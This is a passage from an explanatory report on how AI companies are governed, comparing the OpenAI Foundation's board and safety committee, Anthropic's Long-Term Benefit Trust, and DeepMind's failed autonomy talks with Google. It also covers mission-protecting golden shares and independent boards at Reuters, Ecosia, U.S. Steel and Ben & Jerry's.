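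The suit rests on two laws that apply to any business. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably harms the public, and lets a judge order the defendant to stop the harm or repair it. Local governments in California have used public nuisance law to make former manufacturers of lead paint pay for removing the paint from homes.

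Bonta did not base the suit on the memorandum or on charity law. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention the memorandum, although he filed in the court that the memorandum names for disputes. At least two of OpenAI's promises seem relevant. It agreed to keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others" as it develops AI, and to give the attorney general timely information about its operations.

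He probably had good reasons to leave them out. OpenAI could satisfy a promise to take "measures" by taking almost any. The unfair competition law provides for penalties and lets him argue that OpenAI misled the public. He also doesn't have to prove what the SSC's contract means or what the Foundation's directors knew. The memorandum reserves all his other rights, so he can still enforce it separately.

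The complaint suggests that the regular meetings have not given him what he needs. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the person who negotiated a right to timely information can't get it even with subpoenas, the right isn't working well. OpenAI may have an explanation, such as a risk that detailed descriptions of security flaws would leak.

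ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) first reported the suit without a response from the company. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it, so OpenAI may not formally reply until mid-December or later. It could argue that it has already tightened its controls on testing and that an order to do so is no longer necessary.

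The Foundation is an odd defendant because the attorney general is supposed to protect its assets for the public, and any penalty it paid would come out of those assets. The complaint's introduction treats the charity and the company together as "OpenAI" and doesn't specify what the charity itself did wrong. If the case reaches trial, the Foundation's best defense may be that it didn't know about the failures, which would be embarrassing because its job is to oversee the company.

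Other states are also investigating OpenAI. In June, a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, and it told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). These states can protect their own consumers from OpenAI, but they didn't negotiate the Foundation's rights and can't enforce the state agreements.

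### The board that fired Altman

All of these officials are outsiders. The Foundation's own board can act much faster, and in November 2023 it did.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors fired Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard about the firing only shortly before the public did.

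Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

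The nonprofit had the legal right to fire OpenAI's chief executive, and no court overturned the decision. It still had that right when it gave in. But most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who were free to leave, and a rich partner was ready to hire them all at once. If they had left, the board would have controlled the models but had almost no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

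Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* dates the nonprofit's loss of real control to that month or earlier. After the restructuring, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

That goes a little too far. The firing was an attempt to impose something, and Kolter has since testified that the SSC delayed two models without meeting resistance. But Weissman is right that the nonprofit is not known to have ever prevailed over determined opposition from the company's management.

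The directors also made mistakes that another board could avoid. They asked the staff to accept the loss of a popular leader without a proper explanation, and they had not secured support from a successor or a major investor. A board that delayed a model for two months and explained the danger would ask much less of the staff, and few engineers would resign over it. The SSC's veto is therefore probably easier to use than the power to fire, as long as the committee uses it before a dispute becomes a test of loyalty.

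### The same directors on both boards

In 2023 the nonprofit's board confronted the company's management. The present board would find that harder, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors were also directors of OpenAI Group after the appointments of July and September 2026.

Suppose OpenAI Group's board fights a safety measure and the Foundation considers replacing that board's members. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, six would have to be in favor. Even if Kolter and Christiano, the two who serve only the Foundation, supported the change, they would have to persuade four of the other nine to remove colleagues or even themselves from the Group's board.

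On paper, the overlap between the two boards should matter least for safety. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, and when they sit as OpenAI Group's board, they must consider only the mission on safety and security. On other subjects, the same nine people have two different duties. They would be on both sides of the negotiation if the Foundation asked for more free computing power than the company wanted to give, or if investors offered to buy the Foundation's Class N stock.

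A practical argument for overlapping boards is that directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans, while a separate board with little information might repeat the mistakes of 2023. But the memorandum already lets the SSC's chair observe all of the company board's meetings, so a director can have that knowledge without a vote at the company.

The memorandum required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. Christiano joined on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, called this the "bare minimum" and suggested that OpenAI was responding to the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing seems consistent with that, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone less demanding than Christiano, who publicly puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% over three years.

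The California text calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that OpenAI should have taken one of its existing directors off the company's board. Delaware's announcement calls only for two nonprofit-only directors, and Christiano clearly qualifies as one. Taking an existing director off the company's board would have left eight people on both boards instead of nine.

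Including Christiano, the SSC has five members if none has left, so its votes can't tie when everyone attends. But three of the five are also on the company's board.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training can help a director notice a conflict of interest, though it seems strange for the company to help teach the charity's directors to be independent of the company.

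### What counts as independent

The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The company's board therefore decides which of its own members are independent.

The table lists the Foundation's directors after Christiano's appointment, with the business ties that Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card* cite.

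| Director | Boards | Business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None cited |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | None cited |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | Over $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, a major customer, and owns equity in the chip company Cerebras |
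| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Both | None cited |

Altman is the only employee among the nine directors of OpenAI Group, so eight are independent if only employment counts. If every tie in the table counts, only three are independent, two short of the majority OpenAI promised. Not For Private Gain therefore rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant", while accepting that OpenAI meets it under the employment-only definition.

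The broad count probably overstates the problem. A bank that buys OpenAI's services has little to gain from an unsafe release and could lose a lot if a model broke into its systems. The bank's head may want good prices and early access, but those are weak motives for ignoring a danger.

A personal stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers is a greater concern. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned equity. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, while OpenAI was discussing buying power from it. Someone who owns part of a supplier benefits when OpenAI builds faster, and a safety delay would reduce that benefit. D'Angelo has also been on the SSC.

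Directors can reduce such conflicts by leaving the room while the others vote. OpenAI hasn't published its conflict-of-interest policy or a list of the directors it considers independent, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors left the room in these cases. The critics haven't shown that any of these ties changed a decision about safety.

### The shortage of staff

Even a fully independent board would struggle to oversee thousands of employees part-time. As of September 2026, the Foundation still had no chief executive and no known oversight staff. Its best-known hires manage grants. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its AI resilience work, and Jacob Trefethen leads its life sciences work.

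OpenAI's replies have mostly been about money and results. When it lost its bid to avoid the Musk trial, it said it was focused on empowering the Foundation, "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). It can also point to the delays the SSC obtained without dedicated staff.

The first reply doesn't answer the criticism, because owning a lot of stock doesn't give the Foundation staff to read test results. The delays are better evidence, but they came before the Hugging Face attack. A few full-time staff with access to incident reports might have noticed the containment failures that led up to the attack. The Foundation is entitled to borrow people from OpenAI Group for free, but it would do better to hire its own, because someone whose career depends on the company's managers may hesitate to report on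 them.

The Foundation can easily afford to hire thirty specialists. At $1 million each, they would cost $30 million a year, or 3% of the $1 billion in spending it announced in March 2026.

Not for Private Gain has proposed that the SSC have staff and outside experts, and that the Foundation have a chief executive who is independent of the company, which would rule out Altman. It has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. It wants the attorneys general to require that, for important decisions such as releasing a model, the SSC write down its reasoning at the time and show that it considered only the mission.

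Written records may be the most valuable of these because they would make the Foundation's duties easier to enforce. An attorney general who suspects that the committee gave in to commercial pressure now has to reconstruct its reasoning from emails and memories. A record of what the committee knew and why it approved a model would also help honest directors defend themselves if something later went wrong.

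The Foundation's board could adopt these changes at its next meeting, without a new law or the consent of investors. If it doesn't, California's lawsuit might still lead to them. A settlement could require the Foundation to hire oversight staff and keep records. It could also bind OpenAI Group directly, which the memorandum doesn't clearly do.

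## Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's negotiations with Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has avoided the overlap between boards that weakens OpenAI's arrangement. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees own no Anthropic stock. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also wanted their technology to be controlled partly from outside the company that funded it, but they sold DeepMind first and then spent years trying to negotiate that control.

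### The trustees

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a for-profit company. Like OpenAI Group, it is a PBC, but no charity owns it or appoints its board. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to make most directors answer to someone other than investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim rather than supporting particular people. The trustees must make sure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' interests with its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The OpenAI Foundation's directors instead owe their duty to the mission.

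Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of candidates. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, so management can object to a candidate, but the published terms don't let it reject one.

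Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined that month. Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Another, Christiano, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

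Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees made a career in AI research, which supports his view. Anthropic argues that the trust needs people who understand health, security and democracy because advanced AI will affect all three. That is reasonable for most questions, but trustees who suspect that the directors have underestimated a model's dangers will need technical advice from others, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the company.

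### Four directors out of seven

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which now consists of a single share. That share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has no claim on profits and no vote on other stockholder matters.

Anthropic phased this power in. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was to gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

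The trust is entitled to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but it has not always filled all four of its seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), points out that the seat was still empty in early October. For more than four months, then, the board had three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

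Zinner also notes that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company. Under the certificate in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to stop the deal, or to replace directors who won't, but it doesn't give the trustees the power to veto the deal themselves.

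### No direct veto over models

The trust has no published veto over building or releasing a model. On its first page, Anthropic's SEC prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the trust's authority as electing and removing directors. The filing also states that neither the trust nor its trustees can manage daily business or set strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic likewise wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about advanced AI.

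Some descriptions suggest that the trust has more direct power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. Anthropic (2026) called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when announcing Bernanke's appointment. Both fairly describe what the trust might achieve through directors, but it cannot use such power alone.

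Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees believe could help someone make a biological weapon. They may well know about the risk, because the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to give them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release. They can advise the board to wait. If the board refuses, they can dismiss up to four directors and appoint replacements they expect to delay the release.

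If the Foundation had only Class N stock, which lets it replace OpenAI Group's whole board, it would have to take the same slow route. Anthropic's trustees choose only four of seven directors, so they can be defeated if one of those four sides with the other three. Anthropic is also not known to have a rule like OpenAI Group's that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters, so new directors would still have to weigh the danger against stockholders' interests.

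Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. But Anthropic has not announced any power for the committee to overrule management like the one OpenAI's safety committee has.

The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. The problem is common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and often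 could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies write down, so a company could have clearer rules in private.

### The founders' share

When Anthropic listed, it issued a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The holders of Anthropic's ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%, however many it sells.

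The founders need very little stock to keep this power. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million ordinary shares before the listing, so the seven together owned roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the vote. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so four people with about 1% of the stock could outvote every other stockholder. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary stockholders.

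This share gives the founders control of three board seats, which Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director were to fill. The founders can't use it to elect the other four directors, whom the trust chooses.

The trust and the founders can block each other on some decisions. A Delaware company normally needs approval from both its board and its stockholders to merge or amend its certificate. The trust's directors could refuse to propose a merger, and the founders could vote down one that the directors did propose. But stockholders don't vote on releasing a model, so the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three on that decision.

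The founders also run the company, which may give them more power than their votes do. If the trust's directors overruled Dario Amodei on a major release, he and the other founders could threaten to leave. A similar threat brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

The founders' share expires if the Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Class T has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. At that point, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that hostile stockholders can't use a single year's elections to replace all the directors they elect.

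### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The offering raised nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to seven companies and extra shares for the banks. The trust kept its four seats, but outside investors lost one.

In 2023, Anthropic promised investors a seat so that the board would directly represent their views "into the future". Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, which venture capital funds usually buy, elected one director. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat.

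Anthropic also has a Class N stock, with rights almost the reverse of those of OpenAI Group's Class N. It carries an ordinary claim on profits and no vote except where the law requires one. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, all of it Class N, and neither can elect a director.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic qualifies for Nasdaq's "controlled company" exemption and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. As a side effect, Daniela Amodei, a manager, can serve on that committee and help choose candidates for the board, although Anthropic created the trust to restrain management.

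### What Anthropic tells investors about profit

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares. For example, it says it has already passed up revenue by choosing not to develop image and video generators, because it wanted to use the computing power for research and safety. It also tells buyers of ordinary shares that they generally can't change the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

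This is a clearer warning about money than most companies give, though milder than OpenAI's old advice to think of an investment as a donation. An investor who has read it can hardly claim surprise if Anthropic delays a model. Investors can still sue, and the listing has cut the stake they need to sue over how the directors balance competing interests to $2 million.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in the prospectus, played down AI's dangers and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also points out that the company presents using AI to improve AI as necessary to keep up with rivals, and supports slowing down only if the whole industry does. A general warning that the mission may cost money does not show investors or the public which profitable projects Anthropic would stop on its own.

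### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that people other than the trustees could change it. The trustees were to make most changes by agreement with either the board or the stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

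The company defends this as a "failsafe" for an experiment, since few people get a new form of governance right on the first try. It also addresses Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians whom nobody can discipline, because stockholders would not have to tolerate trustees who used their powers recklessly forever.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the listing, makes the opposite complaint: if stockholders can override the trust, it may be unable to do anything they strongly dislike. The post adds that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise. A critic read the company's founding document for a later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and concluded that the crucial answers were in a separate trust agreement that outsiders couldn't see.

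In October 2026, loops reached much the same conclusion. The certificate then in force did not let other stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent. So any override provision had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published.

The listing seems to have changed who can use such an override. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits and gives them votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breaking on some corporate issues.

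Employees may be better judges of the mission than outside investors, and their vote means that the founders can't abolish the trust alone. But the vote would be a weak check in a crisis. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic's employees might side with leaders they admire and whose decisions affect the value of their stock. Trustees who expect to lose such a vote may avoid confronting those leaders.

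Outsiders have little power to defend the trust. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect and no equivalent of OpenAI's agreement with California. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trustees are supposed to weigh the interests of mostly these same people against everyone else's. They have more reason to sue trustees who neglect investors than trustees who neglect the public.

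Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI Group about its progress toward its mission. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. But Anthropic set its own measures of success, and a commentary in a company report can't replace the text of the trust agreement.

### The trust beside OpenAI's Class N and safety committee

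| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Class N stock | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Elects and removes four of seven | Appoints all and can remove any | No power |
| Vetoing a sale | No published veto; gets notice of some deals and can act through its directors | Yes | Only if the sale is a safety matter |
| Halting a release | Only by persuading or replacing directors | Only by persuading or replacing directors | Yes, directly |
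| Financial stake | None, and trustees own no stock | None needed, though the Foundation separately received 26% of the company | None of its own; it is part of the Foundation |
| Public enforcement | No attorney general's agreement; the company and some stockholders can enforce the trust | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The same two attorneys general |
| Ease of amendment | Trustees can agree to changes; others can also override them with enough votes | Needs the Foundation's consent, but its board can give up the stock after giving notice | Depends on an unpublished contract; California gets notice of material changes |

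The OpenAI Foundation's rights are stronger on paper in almost every row, but Anthropic's trustees have fewer reasons not to use theirs. They don't sit on the company's board and would lose no money on its stock if they delayed a product. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar who analysed OpenAI's old structure, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the Foundation's directors on OpenAI's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

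Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Choosing the Foundation's directors is a similar gamble, but the risk is greater at Anthropic because no public official can step in if the trustees do nothing. Anthropic's trust would be considerably stronger if it had a right to halt a release, as would OpenAI's safety committee if it had members who had no other role at the company.

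### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also held talks with the company, so DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, could negotiate for terms other than price. Google agreed to create an ethics board. *Time* reported in 2024 that the founders had also secured a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

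On paper, this board had more power over AGI than Anthropic's trust has. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's *1843* magazine in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which would put the ethics board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The OpenAI Foundation held a similar right to govern AGI until 2025, but DeepMind's board would have to exercise its right inside a company that Google owned outright.

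Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members. One of Hodson's sources said all three DeepMind founders were on the board. If so, it was not fully independent of DeepMind, though it could still have been independent of Google's management.

The board seems to have done very little. In her 2024 book *Supremacy*, the journalist Parmy Olson describes a 2015 meeting at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk took part, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI as a competitor. That gave Google an understandable reason not to share DeepMind's plans with prominent outsiders, but the companies could have solved this problem by choosing members without competing interests.

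### How the autonomy talks ended

DeepMind's founders then looked for a stronger arrangement. Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure. They considered a form of company common among nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In her book, Olson describes a plan for DeepMind to become a "global interest company", with Google still paying for its research and receiving a licence to use the results.

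This was close to the reverse of OpenAI's restructuring. Google already had both control of DeepMind and the right to its profits, and DeepMind's founders asked it to keep funding the company while giving up much of that control.

Google refused, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. According to Olson's report, Google held that independence made no sense after it had spent so much on the laboratory. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of both.

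Google has a serious defence for keeping control of DeepMind. It paid for years of research that earned almost nothing from outside customers, including the work on predicting protein shapes that later won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. A separate DeepMind would still have needed that money, and an independent board might have been no wiser than Google's executives. Shareholders could also have asked why Google was giving away control of a company it had bought.

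The main criticism is that nobody outside Google can now enforce the terms on which the founders sold DeepMind. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It could do so whatever its executives had promised in 2014. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, and he may have changed his mind for good reasons, since he argued that democracies should lead in AI.

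### Why a seller's leverage fades

Before a sale, the buyer needs the founders' agreement, and they can refuse to sign or go to another bidder. Afterwards, the buyer owns the shares, patents and code, and controls the budget. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. A laboratory that depends so heavily on its owner's money can't easily negotiate to leave.

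The founders can still threaten to resign. That threat may be strong at first, when most of a company's value depends on what a few people know. It weakens as the buyer hires other researchers and learns how the technology works. And if the founders leave, the company keeps the technology they wanted to protect.

A written promise may not help much either. If a parent company breaks a contract with a subsidiary it wholly owns, the subsidiary's directors decide whether to sue, and the parent can replace them. The founders could sue if they had signed the contract personally, but a court might ask what money they had lost. To survive the sale, the right needs an owner the buyer can't dismiss, such as a charity or a trust that holds its own class of stock.

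Anthropic's founders set up such an owner while investors still needed their agreement, and Google accepted shares that can't elect a director. Google still has influence because it supplies Anthropic with computing power and, after the listing, still had up to $10 billion of financing to provide under a separate agreement, subject to conditions. There is no evidence that Google has used those contracts to pressure Anthropic, but the trust's single share gives the trust no say over them.

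## Mission vetoes in companies outside AI

Companies in other industries have used similar rights for decades, and some of those rights have been seriously tested. The guardians of a news agency had to decide whether to waive their veto, and a charity that controlled a chocolate company tried to sell it.

### Reuters and its golden share

In 1941 the newspaper publishers that owned the news agency Reuters agreed on rules now called the Trust Principles. The first is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group, or faction". When the owners listed the company on the stock market in 1984, they created a golden share to keep that promise. A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder block specified decisions.

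A separate company holds the share, and its directors, called trustees, must use it to uphold the Principles. Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018) describes the original terms, under which the trustees could veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and limit every other shareholder to 15%. Anyone who exceeded the limit would lose the votes on that holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess. The trustees say they defeated attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing to relax the limit.

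In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for $17.2 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own about 53% of the combined business, according to Finextra's *Reuters agrees to Thomson takeover*. That was more than three times the limit on a single owner's stake, and the trustees could have refused to allow it. Instead they exempted Woodbridge for as long as the Thomson family controls it, and the deal closed in April 2008.

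A journalists' union official told Press Gazette that the "so-called safeguards are worthless". The wording of the first principle supported the union's view, since a family with 53% of a company is plainly one interest. But the fifth principle requires Reuters to spare no effort to keep its leading position in the news business, and the trustees thought the merger would secure its finances. They also believed the Thomsons had a good record of leaving their newspapers alone. The trustees had to choose between two of their own principles, and the golden share came with no rule for which should take priority.

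In return, Woodbridge promised to vote in support of the Principles and, unless the trustees consented, to transfer its shares only to someone who had made the same promise. If its stake falls to 35% or below, the trustees regain their old powers. Those powers still apply against any other buyer. If someone without the trustees' approval acquires 15% of the votes, or tries to take control by acquiring 30%, the golden share gains enough votes to cancel out the buyer's or to decide any shareholder resolution.

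The trustees bargained again in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to investors led by Blackstone. They supported the sale. In the same deal, Reuters got a 30-year contract to supply the business with news, and the trustees got a veto over any sale of the news agency or other major transaction involving it.

So the trustees have used their veto mostly as a bargaining tool. The Principles are still in the company's founding documents, and Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* still lists the veto over a sale of the agency. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the golden share, because the controlling family said from the start that it agreed with the Principles.

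The trustees have one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation's directors in how they are chosen. A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and only two of its members represent the company's board. Other members come from press associations, and the chairman appoints two more after consulting the European Court of Human Rights.

### Golden shares that only block a sale

In a steward-owned company, the people who run the business hold the votes, but they can't sell control for a profit. To stop later managers from undoing this, the company typically gives an outside foundation about 1% of the votes and a veto over any sale or change to the structure. The Purpose Foundation, a European nonprofit, holds such a share in Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees.

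The foundation gets no dividends and would make no money from a sale, so a bidder has little to offer it.

The Purpose Foundation is not known to have blocked a sale. Founders who accept such a veto rarely want to sell, and a buyer who reads the company's articles will probably look elsewhere. These golden shares may therefore work well without the foundation ever refusing a sale, but there is no public evidence of how one would hold up against a very large offer.

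A government's golden share has worked quickly. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a share that let it veto the closing of certain plants. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois but dropped the plan within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary had threatened to use the veto. The veto covered a specific decision, and the government, unlike most charities, had other ways to pressure the company.

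### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board inside Ben & Jerry's "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the essential elements of the brand. Unilever got authority over finances, operations and everything else the agreement didn't assign to the board. The independent directors chose their own successors.

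This arrangement worked for about two decades, while Ben & Jerry's took political positions that most companies of its size would have avoided. It broke down over a decision that involved both the brand's social mission and its business operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand's Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would continue sales in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in July 2022 to block the deal (Fortune, 2022).

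The merger agreement gave the board grounds to call the sale a matter of mission and brand, but it also gave Unilever grounds to call it an ordinary sale of a business. In August 2022 a judge declined to stop the deal because the board hadn't shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the mission.

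The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. It later also accused Unilever of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Unilever maintained that it had acted within its contractual rights, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. Magnum went further than Unilever had by introducing nine-year term limits for Ben & Jerry's directors and applying them retroactively, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the board's eight members were gone, and Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.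 Independent directors also accused Magnum of blocking a new appointment.

Magnum argued that the departing directors had become ineligible and that it wanted to protect the social mission for the long term. Mittal called this "inverted logic", because the board existed to protect the mission from the owner. A nine-year limit is not unusual in itself, since Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a sign that a director may no longer be independent. But the parent imposed this limit on people who were suing it, which makes it hard to see as routine.

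The mission board's money was vulnerable too. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by Ben & Jerry's, says the company's parent stopped providing money already approved under the merger agreement. In March 2026 the court let the foundation join the lawsuit (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen has turned to public pressure, with a "Free Ben & Jerry's" campaign to make Magnum sell the brand (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

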